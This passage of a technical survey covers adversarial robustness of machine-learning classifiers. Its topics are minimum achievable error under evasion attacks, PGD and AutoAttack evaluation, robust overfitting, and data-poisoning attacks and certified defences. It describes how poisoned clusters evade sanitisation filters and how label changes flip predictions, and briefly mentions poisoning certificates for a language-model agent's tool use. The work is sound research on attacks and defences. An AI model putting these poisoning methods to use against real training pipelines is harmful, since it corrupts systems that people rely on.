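Bhagoji and colleagues computed the minimum error for 3s against 7s in MNIST, and for classes 3 and 7 in CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Under ℓ∞ changes, the minimum was zero except at ε = ½, where an attacker can turn every picture the same uniform grey and the minimum is 50%. Under ℓ2 changes, it rose gradually with ε, and trained networks had higher error than this minimum. Beyond an ℓ2 radius of 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10, robust training no longer converged.

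With more than two classes, the minimum error depends on which larger groups of images the attacker can make coincide, as well as which pairs. Take three equally likely images from different classes. If the attacker can make any two of them coincide, but not all three at once, the minimum error is one half. If all three can coincide, it is two thirds. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) lists every group of images that an attacker could make coincide and finds the minimum by linear programming. The lists become too long for large data sets, so for ten classes the paper gives upper and lower limits on the minimum, which nearly agree when ε is small.

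They compared these limits with the best certified models, which come with a proof that no permitted change can cause an error on a certain share of images. The last column of the table counts every image without such a proof as an error.

| Data set | ℓ2 radius | Lowest possible error | Best certified model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0% | 27% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0% | 60% |
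| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0% | 80% |

Certification can overstate a model's error, because the proof may fail on an image that no attack could make the model misclassify. But Dai and colleagues also attacked a network trained to tell planes, birds and ships apart. Its error stayed around 60%, compared with 67% for guessing, at a radius where the minimum possible error was close to zero. They attribute the gap above the minimum to the network's limited flexibility or to problems in training it.

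*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) extended the two-class method to cross-entropy, the loss most classifiers minimise in training, and again found a gap at larger radii. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) used optimal transport to derive bounds from the geometry of the classes.

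The minimum error on a set of training images tends to be lower than the minimum on the whole distribution, so a minimum of zero on the training images does not mean that zero is achievable on new ones. The classifier that attains zero can treat the surroundings of each training image as a special case, but the distribution contains many more images, and some of them will be close to images of another class.

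Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, tried to account for uncertainty in the distribution. They estimated that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49%; the best method of 2023 had reached 62.84%. Unlike the matching calculation, this limit depends on an estimate of how the classes overlap.

### Scaling and human performance

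Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, approached the limit through experiments. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. They then fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains no matter how large N and D become. E and the other constants are fitted, and B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images. Even with perfect images, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. But E describes one family of networks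 and one style of training, so it is not a lower bound for every learner.

Their best network kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 test images it had failed on. Assuming they would have recognised all the others, their average accuracy on the full set of attacked images would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

Part of the remaining error comes from the definition of robust test error, which assumes that an image keeps its label after any permitted change. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For about two fifths of these, the network and most people gave the same wrong answer. Removing all 727 images from the test raised the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

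The figure for humans is a rough guide. It comes from only three people, all researchers on the project, who also made mistakes on the unaltered versions of these images. The attacks were designed to fool the network, so changes designed to fool people might have lowered human accuracy further.

Still, the study suggests that small changes do not force most of the network's error on every possible learner. The network got 26.3% of the attacked images wrong, and 7.3 percentage points of this came from images whose label no longer fitted. The other 19 points came from images that people could usually still recognise.

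### Robust accuracy in 2026

Progress on this benchmark has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had 75.28% accuracy under attack, less than two points above Bartoldson and colleagues' network. All 98 models in this category averaged 53.44%. The newest CIFAR-10 entries dated from 2024.

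Smaller networks trained with less compute do much worse than the leading model. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% for a ResNet-18 trained with a fast method and presents this as the best result among such methods.

Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. The leading robust model on CIFAR-10 classifies 93.6% of them correctly, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%. Some of this difference comes from the choice of network. Bunzel found that robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, and 12 points less accurate than the best ordinary model.

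## How much does error under evasion attacks depend on the attacker's search and the training method?

Error under evasion attacks depends heavily on both the attacker's search and the training method. On CIFAR-10, a weak search has overstated one network's accuracy under attack by more than 10 percentage points. Better training methods, larger networks and extra data have together raised accuracy under strong attacks by about 15 points. Unlike a better training method, a better search changes only the estimate of a finished model's error, not the error itself.

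### Projected gradient descent

For a neural network, finding the worst permitted change to an image exactly is computationally intractable (NP-hard), so attackers search for a good one. The usual search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random permitted change δ and repeats the step

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g))

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, so each colour value moves by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. Although the D in PGD stands for "descent", the attack performs gradient ascent on the loss. Clipping then keeps every value within ε of the original. Suppose ε is 8/255, α is 2/255 and a colour value starts 3/255 above the original. If raising it keeps increasing the loss, it moves to 5/255 above the original, then 7/255, and then stops at the limit of 8/255. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so the value can reverse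 direction if changes elsewhere in the image mean that lowering it would now raise the loss.

The fast gradient sign method takes a single large step to the limit on how much the input may change. Suppose that limit is 8/255, and the loss rises until a change of 3/255 but is back at its starting level by 8/255. The single step then gains nothing, while an attack that takes small steps ends up near the peak.

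In adversarial training, the learner runs PGD on each batch of images and trains on the altered ones. Researchers also run PGD on test images to evaluate a model, and report robust accuracy, the share of these images that the model still classifies correctly. The attack shortfall is the difference between this figure and the accuracy against a perfect attacker.

### Weak and strong evaluations

A model can defeat a gradient search without being robust, which researchers call gradient masking. This can happen, for example, if the model's loss is almost flat close to each image but rises sharply further out, still within the permitted distance. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports that many published defences relied on gradient masking until Athalye, Carlini and Wagner exposed them in 2018.

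*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) tested the same CIFAR-10 networks against 40 steps of PGD and against a stronger suite of three searches. Each search maximises a different loss, runs for 100 or 200 steps and restarts from 5 or 10 random points. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for networks trained with 500,000 extra unlabelled images. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that adds a penalty for predictions that change under attack. The margin is the score of the best wrong class minus the score of the right one.

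| Training method | What the training search maximises | 40-step PGD | Stronger suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cross-entropy loss | 61.46 | 58.41 |
| Standard | Change in the prediction | 59.49 | 56.89 |
| Standard | Margin | 61.53 | 55.18 |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy loss | 61.25 | 58.98 |
| TRADES | Change in the prediction | 61.11 | 59.45 |
| TRADES | Margin | 61.37 | 57.82 |

The network that looks most robust under the weaker attack is the least robust under the stronger one. Its training and the 40-step evaluation both used a search that maximised the margin, so the network may have learned to resist that particular kind of search.

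The largest drop that Gowal and colleagues report is for a network trained with another variant, MART. Its robust accuracy fell from 71.08% under 20-step PGD to 60.63% under the stronger suite. Their best network without extra data lost only about one point, from 58.22% under 40-step PGD to 57.14% under the stronger suite. Because the drop varies this much, no fixed correction can convert accuracy under a weak attack into accuracy under a strong one.

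A weak evaluation can also mislead researchers about which training method is better. Using PGD, Rice and colleagues found that standard adversarial training did as well as TRADES if they kept the best network from any point in training. Without the extra images, Gowal and colleagues' networks were also nearly tied under 40-step PGD, with 53.87% accuracy for standard training and 53.85% for TRADES. Under the stronger suite, TRADES led by 51.91% to 50.80%.

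Most researchers now use AutoAttack. Gowal and colleagues' suite usually gives similar results, which differed from AutoAttack's by 0.04 and 0.06 points for two published networks. But two of the suite's three searches come from AutoAttack, so both suites could miss the same harmful inputs.

### Searching harder during training

A poor search during training leads to a worse model. Gowal and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps during training and evaluated every network with the stronger suite. These are the results without extra data, in per cent.

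| Search steps in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.31 | 33.48 |
| 2 | 87.84 | 47.75 |
| 4 | 87.98 | 47.91 |
| 8 | 86.32 | 50.05 |
| 10 | 84.85 | 50.80 |
| 16 | 85.90 | 51.31 |

Going from 4 to 8 steps added 2.14 points, from 8 to 10 added 0.75, and from 10 to 16 added 0.51. The paper's text gives the first gain as 2.59, which does not match its table. The last gain is close to the noise. The 10-step figure is an average over ten networks with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, whereas the other settings usually used the better of two trained networks.

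Beyond ten steps, other changes help more than adding steps. Adding the unlabelled images raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 58.41%, and the largest network in a comparison of sizes reached 53.24% without them. Weight averaging, which evaluates a running average of the parameters instead of their latest values, added about 1.4 points. Gowal and colleagues combined several such changes and reached 57.20% without extra data and 65.88% with it.

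### Why does robust accuracy fall late in training?

Longer training usually doesn't raise an ordinary network's error on new images, but it does raise an adversarially trained network's error on new images that have been attacked. In one of Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, error on attacked test images was 43.2% shortly after the first cut in step size, at epoch 100, and 51.4% at the end of training, at epoch 200. Error on attacked training images kept falling throughout, and error on unaltered test images fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%.

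They called this robust overfitting and found it on every data set they tried. Robust error rose from 39.0% to 45.6% on SVHN, from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100, and from 62.7% to 85.5% on ImageNet. The limit on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, was 4/255.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Using 1,000 held-out images to choose when to stop gave a ResNet-18 a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the best stopping point in hindsight. Other common remedies for overfitting did less well when training ran to the end. Blanking out random patches of the training images gave an error of 48.8%, and penalising large weights gave 55.2%. Only combining early stopping with extra unlabelled images clearly beat early stopping alone, with an error of 40.2%.

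Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Overfitting or Underfitting?*, argue instead that the main cause is that the training attack becomes too weak for the model. Training can lower the loss either by making the model robust or by making the attack's search fail, and standard methods never adjust the search to compensate. Li and colleagues measure this attack shortfall as the difference between the highest loss that any permitted change to the input can cause and the loss that the training attack causes.

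Their clearest evidence comes from training with the fast gradient sign method. The network's accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 44.36% after epoch 20 to 0% after epoch 21. To see how the training attack had changed, they tested its altered images on a separate, robust network. From the same epoch onwards, the alterations did no more harm than random noise.

Training with 10-step PGD led to a slower decline, from 47.43% at epoch 30 to 31.71% at epoch 200. For a network trained with 5-step PGD, the gap in loss between the 5-step attack and a 20-step attack kept widening.

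Li and colleagues then strengthened the attack during training by adjusting its starting point and step size to raise the loss, which largely prevented the collapse in single-step training. Their full method, APART, also perturbs the signals inside the network. It reached 49.30% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.43% for training with 10-step PGD, and took less than a quarter of the time per epoch.

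### One explanation or two?

Rice and colleagues argue that catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse in single-step training, is a separate problem from robust overfitting. A strong attack on the *training* images exposes catastrophic overfitting, because the model resists only the weak attack it trained on, whereas robust overfitting does not show up on those images.

The earlier split of test loss into parts also applies here if "loss" means the worst loss that any permitted change can cause. The damage from catastrophic overfitting is optimisation error, because the loss is high even on the training data, whereas the damage from robust overfitting is generalisation error, because the training loss is low but the test loss is high.

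The evidence supports Li and colleagues' explanation for single-step training, but is much weaker for multi-step training. Rice and colleagues measured training and test error with the same kind of attack. If that attack had simply become weaker, both errors should have fallen, but test error rose. The explanation could still hold if the search fails only near the training images. A strong attack on those images late in training would settle this. Li and colleagues found a widening gap in loss, which suggests such a failure but does not show how many training images a stronger attack would make the model misclassify.

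Rice and colleagues prevented the collapse in single-step training under ℓ∞ changes by using a smaller attack step, but robust overfitting still occurred. Under ℓ2 changes, robust error rose by 2.4 points late in single-step training and by 2.7 points late in 10-step training. If a weak training attack were the main cause of robust overfitting, the rise should have been larger with the single-step attack.

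APART's success is not conclusive, because perturbing the inside of a network may reduce overfitting for other reasons. When Li and colleagues removed these internal perturbations and kept only the adjustable attack, accuracy was 46.35%, below that of 10-step PGD. They also did not evaluate with AutoAttack, so some of APART's advantage could come from gradient masking.

More recent work also treats the two problems separately. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* attributes the collapse in single-step training to a drift in the network's weights. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute robust overfitting largely to chance differences between a finite training set and the true distribution. They first trained against a broader attacker, which could move some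 images further than others as long as the average change stayed within a limit, but robust accuracy still fell late in training. They then changed the training objective to allow for chance differences as well, and report that this greatly reduced the decline.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the test loss under attack is no higher than their training objective. The guarantee is meaningful only if its allowance for chance exceeds the number of small regions needed to cover all possible images, divided by the number of training images and multiplied by a logarithmic factor. They argue that this condition is practical because CIFAR-10 images vary in only about 26 independent ways. But splitting each of these into just two would give 2²⁶, or about 67 million, regions, which is more than 1,300 per training image. An allowance that large would let the attacker replace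 almost the whole distribution, so the theorem does not explain the improvement seen in practice.

### When a weaker training attack works better

With very little data, adversarial training can make a model less robust. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) proves this for a linear classifier. In the paper's setup, the first coordinate of each input is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other. The remaining coordinates are noise, and they outnumber the training examples. The attacker can change only the first coordinate, by less than r/2, so the classes remain distinguishable.

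With so few examples, the learner can separate the training data using the noise alone. Training against changes of size ε_train shrinks the useful signal from r/2 to r/2 − ε_train, so the learner relies more on the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, the robust error against test changes of size ε_test is

Φ( −(r/2 − ε_train)(r/2 − ε_test) / m )

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and m is the margin by which the noise alone can separate the training examples. With 50 examples in 1,000 dimensions, m is about 4.5. If r = 12 and ε_test = 4, the robust error is about 0.4% with ordinary training, 4% with ε_train = 2, and 19% with ε_train = 4, which matches the test attack.

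With few training pictures, adversarial training also gave higher robust error than ordinary training on real images when the attacks hid part of what identifies the object. One experiment used 20 training pictures of birds and an attacker who could darken or brighten the bird. With early stopping in both cases, robust error was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training. Adversarial training began to help at roughly 200 pictures.

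Most of these experiments weaken the training attack by shrinking the permitted change, which alters the threat model used in training. One experiment also varies search quality. In it, the attacker covers a 2 × 2 patch of a CIFAR-10 image, and during training the learner looks for the worst patch among a limited number of promising locations. Clarysse and colleagues report that checking more locations made the final model less robust when data were scarce. At test time they checked every location, so the measured errors have no attack shortfall.

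These results do not conflict with the gains from extra PGD steps, because Gowal and colleagues used the whole CIFAR-10 training set and small changes spread over the image, which remove little information about its class.

### An instability that more data does not remove

Uniform stability, which limits generalisation error under Byzantine failures and poisoning, also applies to adversarial training. The learner minimises the worst loss that a permitted change to an input can cause, and this worst-case loss is not smooth in the parameters. A tiny change in the parameters can make a quite different image the worst input, which makes the gradient jump. SMEA has a similar problem when it suddenly selects a different group of workers.

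An example with a single parameter θ shows this. Suppose the loss on an input x is −θx, and the attacker can change x by up to ε. The worst-case loss is −θx + ε|θ|, and its gradient is −x + ε for positive θ and −x − ε for negative θ. Two models start at θ = 0.01 and θ = −0.01, with ε = 0.1 and a step size of 1. An ordinary gradient step moves both by x, so they stay 0.02 apart. A gradient step on the worst-case loss reverses their order and leaves them 0.18 apart.

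Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, show that the jump is limited. If the gradient changes by at most M times the change in the input, the jump is at most 2Mε. For convex losses, gradients no longer than C, n training examples and T steps of size γ, this gives

generalisation error ≤ 2γCT · [Mε + C/n]

When ε = 0, the bound is the one Hardt and colleagues proved for ordinary training. The term Mε does not shrink as n grows. If C and M were both 1, ε were 8/255, and there were 50,000 training examples, Mε would be about 1,600 times as large as C/n.

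Xiao and colleagues add a standard bound on optimisation error, D²/(γT) + C²γ, where D is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones. More steps reduce the optimisation error but raise the generalisation bound, so the total is lowest at an intermediate number of steps. They suggest this may explain robust overfitting. Even with unlimited data and the best stopping point, the total bound stays above 2D√(2CMε).

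The bound also allows for imperfect training attacks. A weak search can at most triple the term Mε, which is consistent with weak training attacks worsening generalisation but doesn't prove that they do.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that, for some losses with gradient jumps of this size, changing one training example moves the final parameters by at least the order of

γ · [Mε√T + CT/n]

This shows that the ε term is more than an artefact of the proof, although it grows only with √T here, compared with T in the upper bound. The result concerns the distance between parameters for stochastic gradient descent on specially chosen losses, so it does not establish a minimum test error.

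In experiments with a fixed step size and perturbation limits from 2/255 to 10/255, robust test accuracy fell faster late in training when the limit was larger. This fits the theory, although the networks do not satisfy its convexity assumption.

### Changing the training method

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, designed a learner whose stability bound has no ε term. The attacker's permitted changes stay the same. The learner keeps two sets of parameters, w and a slower-moving anchor u, and repeats two steps:

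1. Train w to minimise the loss under attack plus a penalty, (p/2)‖w − u‖², for moving away from the anchor.
2. Move u part of the way towards w.

If the loss is convex, the penalty gives the problem in step 1 a single solution. Replacing one of the n training examples moves this solution by at most 2C/(np). The anchor moves by γp(w − u), so in each round the replacement adds at most γp × 2C/(np) = 2γC/n to the distance between the anchors of the runs with and without it. The anchor is in effect descending a smooth function, so existing differences do not grow. If the learner solves step 1 accurately enough, the generalisation error after T rounds is at most 2γC²T/n, as in ordinary training.

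The method also has a guarantee for "weakly convex" losses, which become convex when a large enough quadratic term is added. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge a gap between this assumption and real deep networks.

In experiments on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robust test accuracy no longer fell late in training. Training still used ordinary PGD, which is further evidence that fixing robust overfitting does not require a stronger training attack.

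On CIFAR-10 without extra data, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.91% to 55.23% with TRADES, but only from 50.80% to 51.66% with standard adversarial training. The theory's stability guarantee may not explain these gains, because Gowal and colleagues reached 52.31% by adding weight averaging, which has no such guarantee, to standard adversarial training.

With extra data, the new method reached 59.14% in standard adversarial training, compared with 58.41% for the baseline. But the baseline used equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled images in each batch, while the new method used a ratio of three to seven. Gowal and colleagues had already reached 59.36% at that ratio without averaging.

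### Is the remaining gap intrinsic?

The ε term in the 2022 bound comes from combining this threat model with stochastic gradient descent. It remains however much data the learner has, but the 2024 method removes it, under the theory's assumptions, without restricting the attacker. The term is therefore part of the worst-case error for one learner, and another learner may avoid it.

The same caution applies to the measured gap between accuracy on unaltered and attacked images, since even a strong evaluation tests only one network at a time. The 2024 bound does not rule out a need for extra training data like the one Schmidt and colleagues proved for normally distributed data, because one of its terms shrinks only as the training set grows.

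## Why are lower bounds on an attacker's harm hard to prove?

Any successful attack proves a lower bound on an attacker's harm, but only for one learner and one data set, and the worst-case harm may be far higher. Attacks close to the worst case are hard to find because the attacker has to predict the outcome of a whole training run. A bound that holds for every learner is even harder to prove, since it has to cover learners that nobody has built.

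### Failed attacks and averages

A failed attack does not show how much harm the worst attack could do, and some defences against poisoning have looked strong only because researchers tested them on attacks that were not designed to evade them. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied learners that discard unusual-looking examples before training. None of the existing attacks they tried got past these filters, so they designed new ones to evade them. Poison equal to 3% of the clean data then raised a linear classifier's error from 3% to 24% on Enron spam, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews.

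One method of attack is to place poisoned examples close together. A filter that removes examples far from their nearest neighbours will keep such a cluster, however far it is from the clean data.

Averages can also hide the worst case. Targeted attacks try to change the prediction for one chosen test input. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticize the usual practice of reporting average success over random targets. Some inputs are much easier to attack than others, so the average doesn't show how well an attack works on the easiest or hardest targets.

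### A search that contains the whole of training

The poisoner's problem has the learner's problem inside it:

maximise over permitted poison P: test error of θ(P), where θ(P) is the result of training on the clean data and P

Every candidate P needs its own training run. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) describes its version of the problem as strongly NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time.

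Finding the smallest successful attack is hard even for linear classifiers and an attacker who can change only labels. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved that it is NP-complete to find the fewest label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and also gives a chosen test input the label the attacker wants. Their proof encodes vertex cover, a known hard problem that asks for the fewest points in a network that touch every link. Each point and each link becomes a training example, and for every link the attacker has to change the label of the link or of one of its ends. A triangle, for example, requires two changes.

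The published proof does not account for the classifier's constant term, which can break this encoding. The conclusion still holds, because finding the linear classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on a data set is already NP-hard.

For large data sets, Gupta and colleagues bound the number of changes an attacker needs rather than compute it exactly. They get the lower bound by splitting the data into small parts, solving each part exactly and adding up the results. A quick search for a suitable classifier gives the upper bound. On the Census Income data, with 80,136 training examples, the attacker needs at least 87 changes on average, and 2,542 are enough.

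Even the 2,542 changes show only that a suitable classifier exists, and training may produce a different one. When the researchers made the changes and trained ordinary classifiers, the chosen input received the attacker's label only about a third of the time.

NP-hardness concerns exact solutions to the hardest cases, so an attack that does nearly as much damage as the best one may still be easy to find on a particular data set.

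### Limiting the damage from above

A guarantee that covers every attack shows how far the best known attack could be from the worst case. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, computed such guarantees together with matching attacks. Their learner removes every example outside a permitted region and then trains a linear classifier with a convex loss. The attacker adds poison equal to a share q of the clean data. For any parameters θ, define

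U(θ) = average loss on the clean data + q × largest loss of any permitted example

Training minimises the total loss on clean and poisoned data, so the trained model's total loss is no higher than that of any fixed θ. For any poison, the total loss of θ is at most U(θ), which is its clean loss plus the poison fraction times its highest loss on any permitted example. If some θ has a clean loss of 0.02 and a loss of at most 0.2 on every permitted example, then 30% poison cannot push the trained model's total loss above 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. Computing U(θ) doesn't require a search over whole data sets, because the worst poison for a fixed θ is many copies of the single worst example.

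The algorithm finds the worst permitted example for the current θ, adjusts θ to lower the loss, and repeats. The upper bound is the lowest U(θ) from any iteration, and the attack is the set of examples the algorithm found. If the permitted region is fixed, the gap between the total loss under this attack and the upper bound shrinks towards zero as the number of poisoned examples grows.

To bound test loss, Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the clean training data represent new data well and that the filter removes little of importance from them. Using a filter that knows the true centre of each class, they certified that 30% poison could cause an error of at most 7% for telling handwritten ones from sevens and 10% for telling dogs from fish. None of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4% on either task. Film reviews were much easier to attack, and 3% poison raised the error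 from 12% to 23%. The gap between the upper bound and the attack was also wider on text, partly because the bound allows fractional word counts, which no real review has.

A real filter has to estimate the class centres from data that may already contain poison. With 30% poison, the attacker could shift these estimates and add examples that the original filter would have removed. Error then reached 40% on the digits and 22% on the dogs and fish. The 7% certificate is correct under its assumptions, but it applies only to a filter that knows the true class centres, which nobody can build in practice. Koh and colleagues also attacked filters fitted to poisoned data, so their higher error on film reviews, 29% against 23%, may come as much from the weaker defence as from better attacks.

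The method does not extend to neural networks. Their losses are not convex, so poisoned data could lead training to a poor solution whose loss is above U(θ).

### Exact certificates

Some recent methods try to compute the worst case. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write the poison, every gradient step and the final test as one large optimisation problem. Each solution the solver finds is a working attack, and each upper limit it proves on the harm any attack can do is a certificate. An attack whose harm equals that limit has a shortfall of zero.

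The lower and upper bounds on an attacker's harm meet only for tiny problems. Sosnin and colleagues trained models with a single linear layer on 80 to 320 examples, with the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed in advance. On a set of 100 points, the solver could prove an attack optimal within an hour only when the attacker could change at most five labels. There are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six labels out of 100.

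Faster methods give looser guarantees. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) tracks a range of possible parameter values through training. The range always contains the true result but can grow until it rules out nothing. On every problem Sosnin and colleagues studied, existing methods of this kind could not guarantee accuracy above zero.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, reached much larger data sets by choosing a learner whose response to label changes is simple. As a network's layers become wider, its training behaves more and more like a kernel method, which compares a new input with every training example. With strong enough regularisation, every example gets equal weight whatever the labels are. For two classes, the prediction is then the sign of

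y₁Q₁ + y₂Q₂ + … + yₙQₙ

where yᵢ is the label of example i, 1 or −1, and Qᵢ measures its similarity to the new input. The best attack changes the labels with the largest contributions first. If the contributions are 4, 3, 3 and −1, the sum is 9. Changing the first label lowers it to 1, and changing the second lowers it to −5, so the attacker needs exactly two changes. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024), which introduced exact certificates for wide networks, had to solve a much harder problem and could handle only a few hundred training examples.

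On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues could certify some test images against 1,000 label changes, or 2% of the training set. But the certificate is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and the network they used on CIFAR-10 had no non-linear units, so it was in effect a linear classifier. Its inputs were features from a separate network trained without labels, which the attacker could not influence.

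The certificate also applies to each test image separately. Suppose each of 3,000 images has some set of 1,000 label changes that would make the model misclassify it. These sets may differ, so there may be no single set that causes all 3,000 errors. Counting the vulnerable images therefore gives only an upper bound on test error, even though the certificate is exact for each image.

| Source | Learner | Training examples | Certificate | Best attack found |
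|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt and colleagues, digits | Linear, idealised filter | 13,007 | At most 7% error with 30% poison | At most 4% error |
| Gupta and colleagues, census | Any linear classifier | 80,136 | At least 87 label changes needed | 2,542 label changes |
| Sosnin and colleagues, two-dimensional points | Linear, on expanded features | 100 | Exact up to 5 label changes | Matches the certificate up to 5 changes |
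| Mohgaonkar and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Infinitely wide network | 50,000 | Exact for each test image | Matches the certificate for each image |

Another option is to change the learner so that it is easier to certify. Partition aggregation splits the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a vote. One changed label can alter only one vote. If 70 of 100 classifiers vote for one class and 29 for the runner-up, no 20 label changes can alter the result. This certificate is usually loose, because it assumes a single change is enough to flip a classifier's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues computed how many changes each classifier can withstand. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, an ensemble of 10 classifiers then withstood 219 label changes on the median image, compared with 173 for an ensemble of 1,000.

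*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies the same idea to language models and certifies an agent's choice of tools when 0.5% of the training data are poisoned. Running many models for each answer takes a lot of compute.

None of the exact methods covers an ordinary deep network trained on thousands of images that the attacker can alter. We therefore do not know how far the strongest attacks on these networks, such as the metagradient attack on CIFAR-10, fall short of the best possible attack.

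### Bounds that hold for every learner

To prove a lower bound that holds for every learner, one needs an attack that works whatever the learner does. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove their poisoning bound with such an attack, which makes two situations look identical to the server. Schmidt and colleagues' evasion bound for Gaussian data also holds for every learner. Both bounds rely on data chosen to suit the proof.

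*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) proved a poisoning bound that holds for any data distribution and any deterministic learner. If a random draw of training examples has some fixed probability, however small, of causing a bad outcome, such as the learner misclassifying a particular input, an attacker can make that outcome almost certain by replacing on the order of √m of the m training examples. The replacements all have correct labels.

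The reason is a property of random samples called concentration of measure. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the chance of at least 5,100 heads is about 2%. If an attacker can then turn 200 tails into heads, the chance rises to about 98%. More generally, an attacker can produce any event that is not too rare from almost every sample of m draws by changing a few multiples of √m draws.

An attacker can see which coin tosses to change, but the useful changes to a learner's training data depend on how training responds to each example. Earlier proofs showed only that such changes exist. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody give an attack that finds them in polynomial time, deciding whether to change each training example as it arrives, without seeing the later ones. The attacker must be able to run the learner and obtain correct labels for the replacement examples.

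The attack in the theorem can only raise the probability of failures that could already happen by chance with clean training data. If a learner's test error is between 4.9% and 5.1% for practically every clean training set, the attack can push it to the top of that range but not to 20%. The attack is a greater threat to individual predictions, which can vary a great deal from one training set to another.

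### Attackers with limited computation

The worst-case harm is taken over every attack that a threat model permits, including those that would take longer than the age of the universe to find. If the most harmful attacks are infeasible to find, a learner may be safe in practice even though its worst-case harm is large. Encryption with short keys is safe in the same practical sense, since an attacker with unlimited time could try every key.

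Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's results limit this hope, because they also include an efficient evasion attack for inputs whose n coordinates are independent. If a classifier starts with some fixed error rate, the attacker can make it misclassify almost every input by changing about √n coordinates.

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) constructed a problem where limiting the attacker's computation protects the learner, in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*. They start with a classifier that is vulnerable to small changes and attach a short digital signature to every input. Only someone with a secret key can produce a signature efficiently, but anyone can check one, and the new classifier rejects any input whose signature does not match. An attacker who alters the input has to forge a new signature, which is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. With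 unlimited time, the attacker could try every possible signature.

Each input also carries the key for checking its signature, so the attacker might try to substitute their own key. Garg and colleagues prevent this by storing the key in an error-correcting code, so that a small change cannot turn one valid key into another.

In another version, the classifier cannot reject inputs and must choose one of two labels. Its error is close to zero against efficient attackers and about one half against attackers with unlimited computation. This is consistent with Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's theorem, which assumes independent coordinates, because a signature depends on the rest of the input.

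Garg and colleagues also proved, conversely, that if the data are easy to sample, any such gap between efficient and unlimited attackers implies that some problems in NP are hard on average, not only in rare cases. They leave open whether practical tasks such as image classification can have such a gap.

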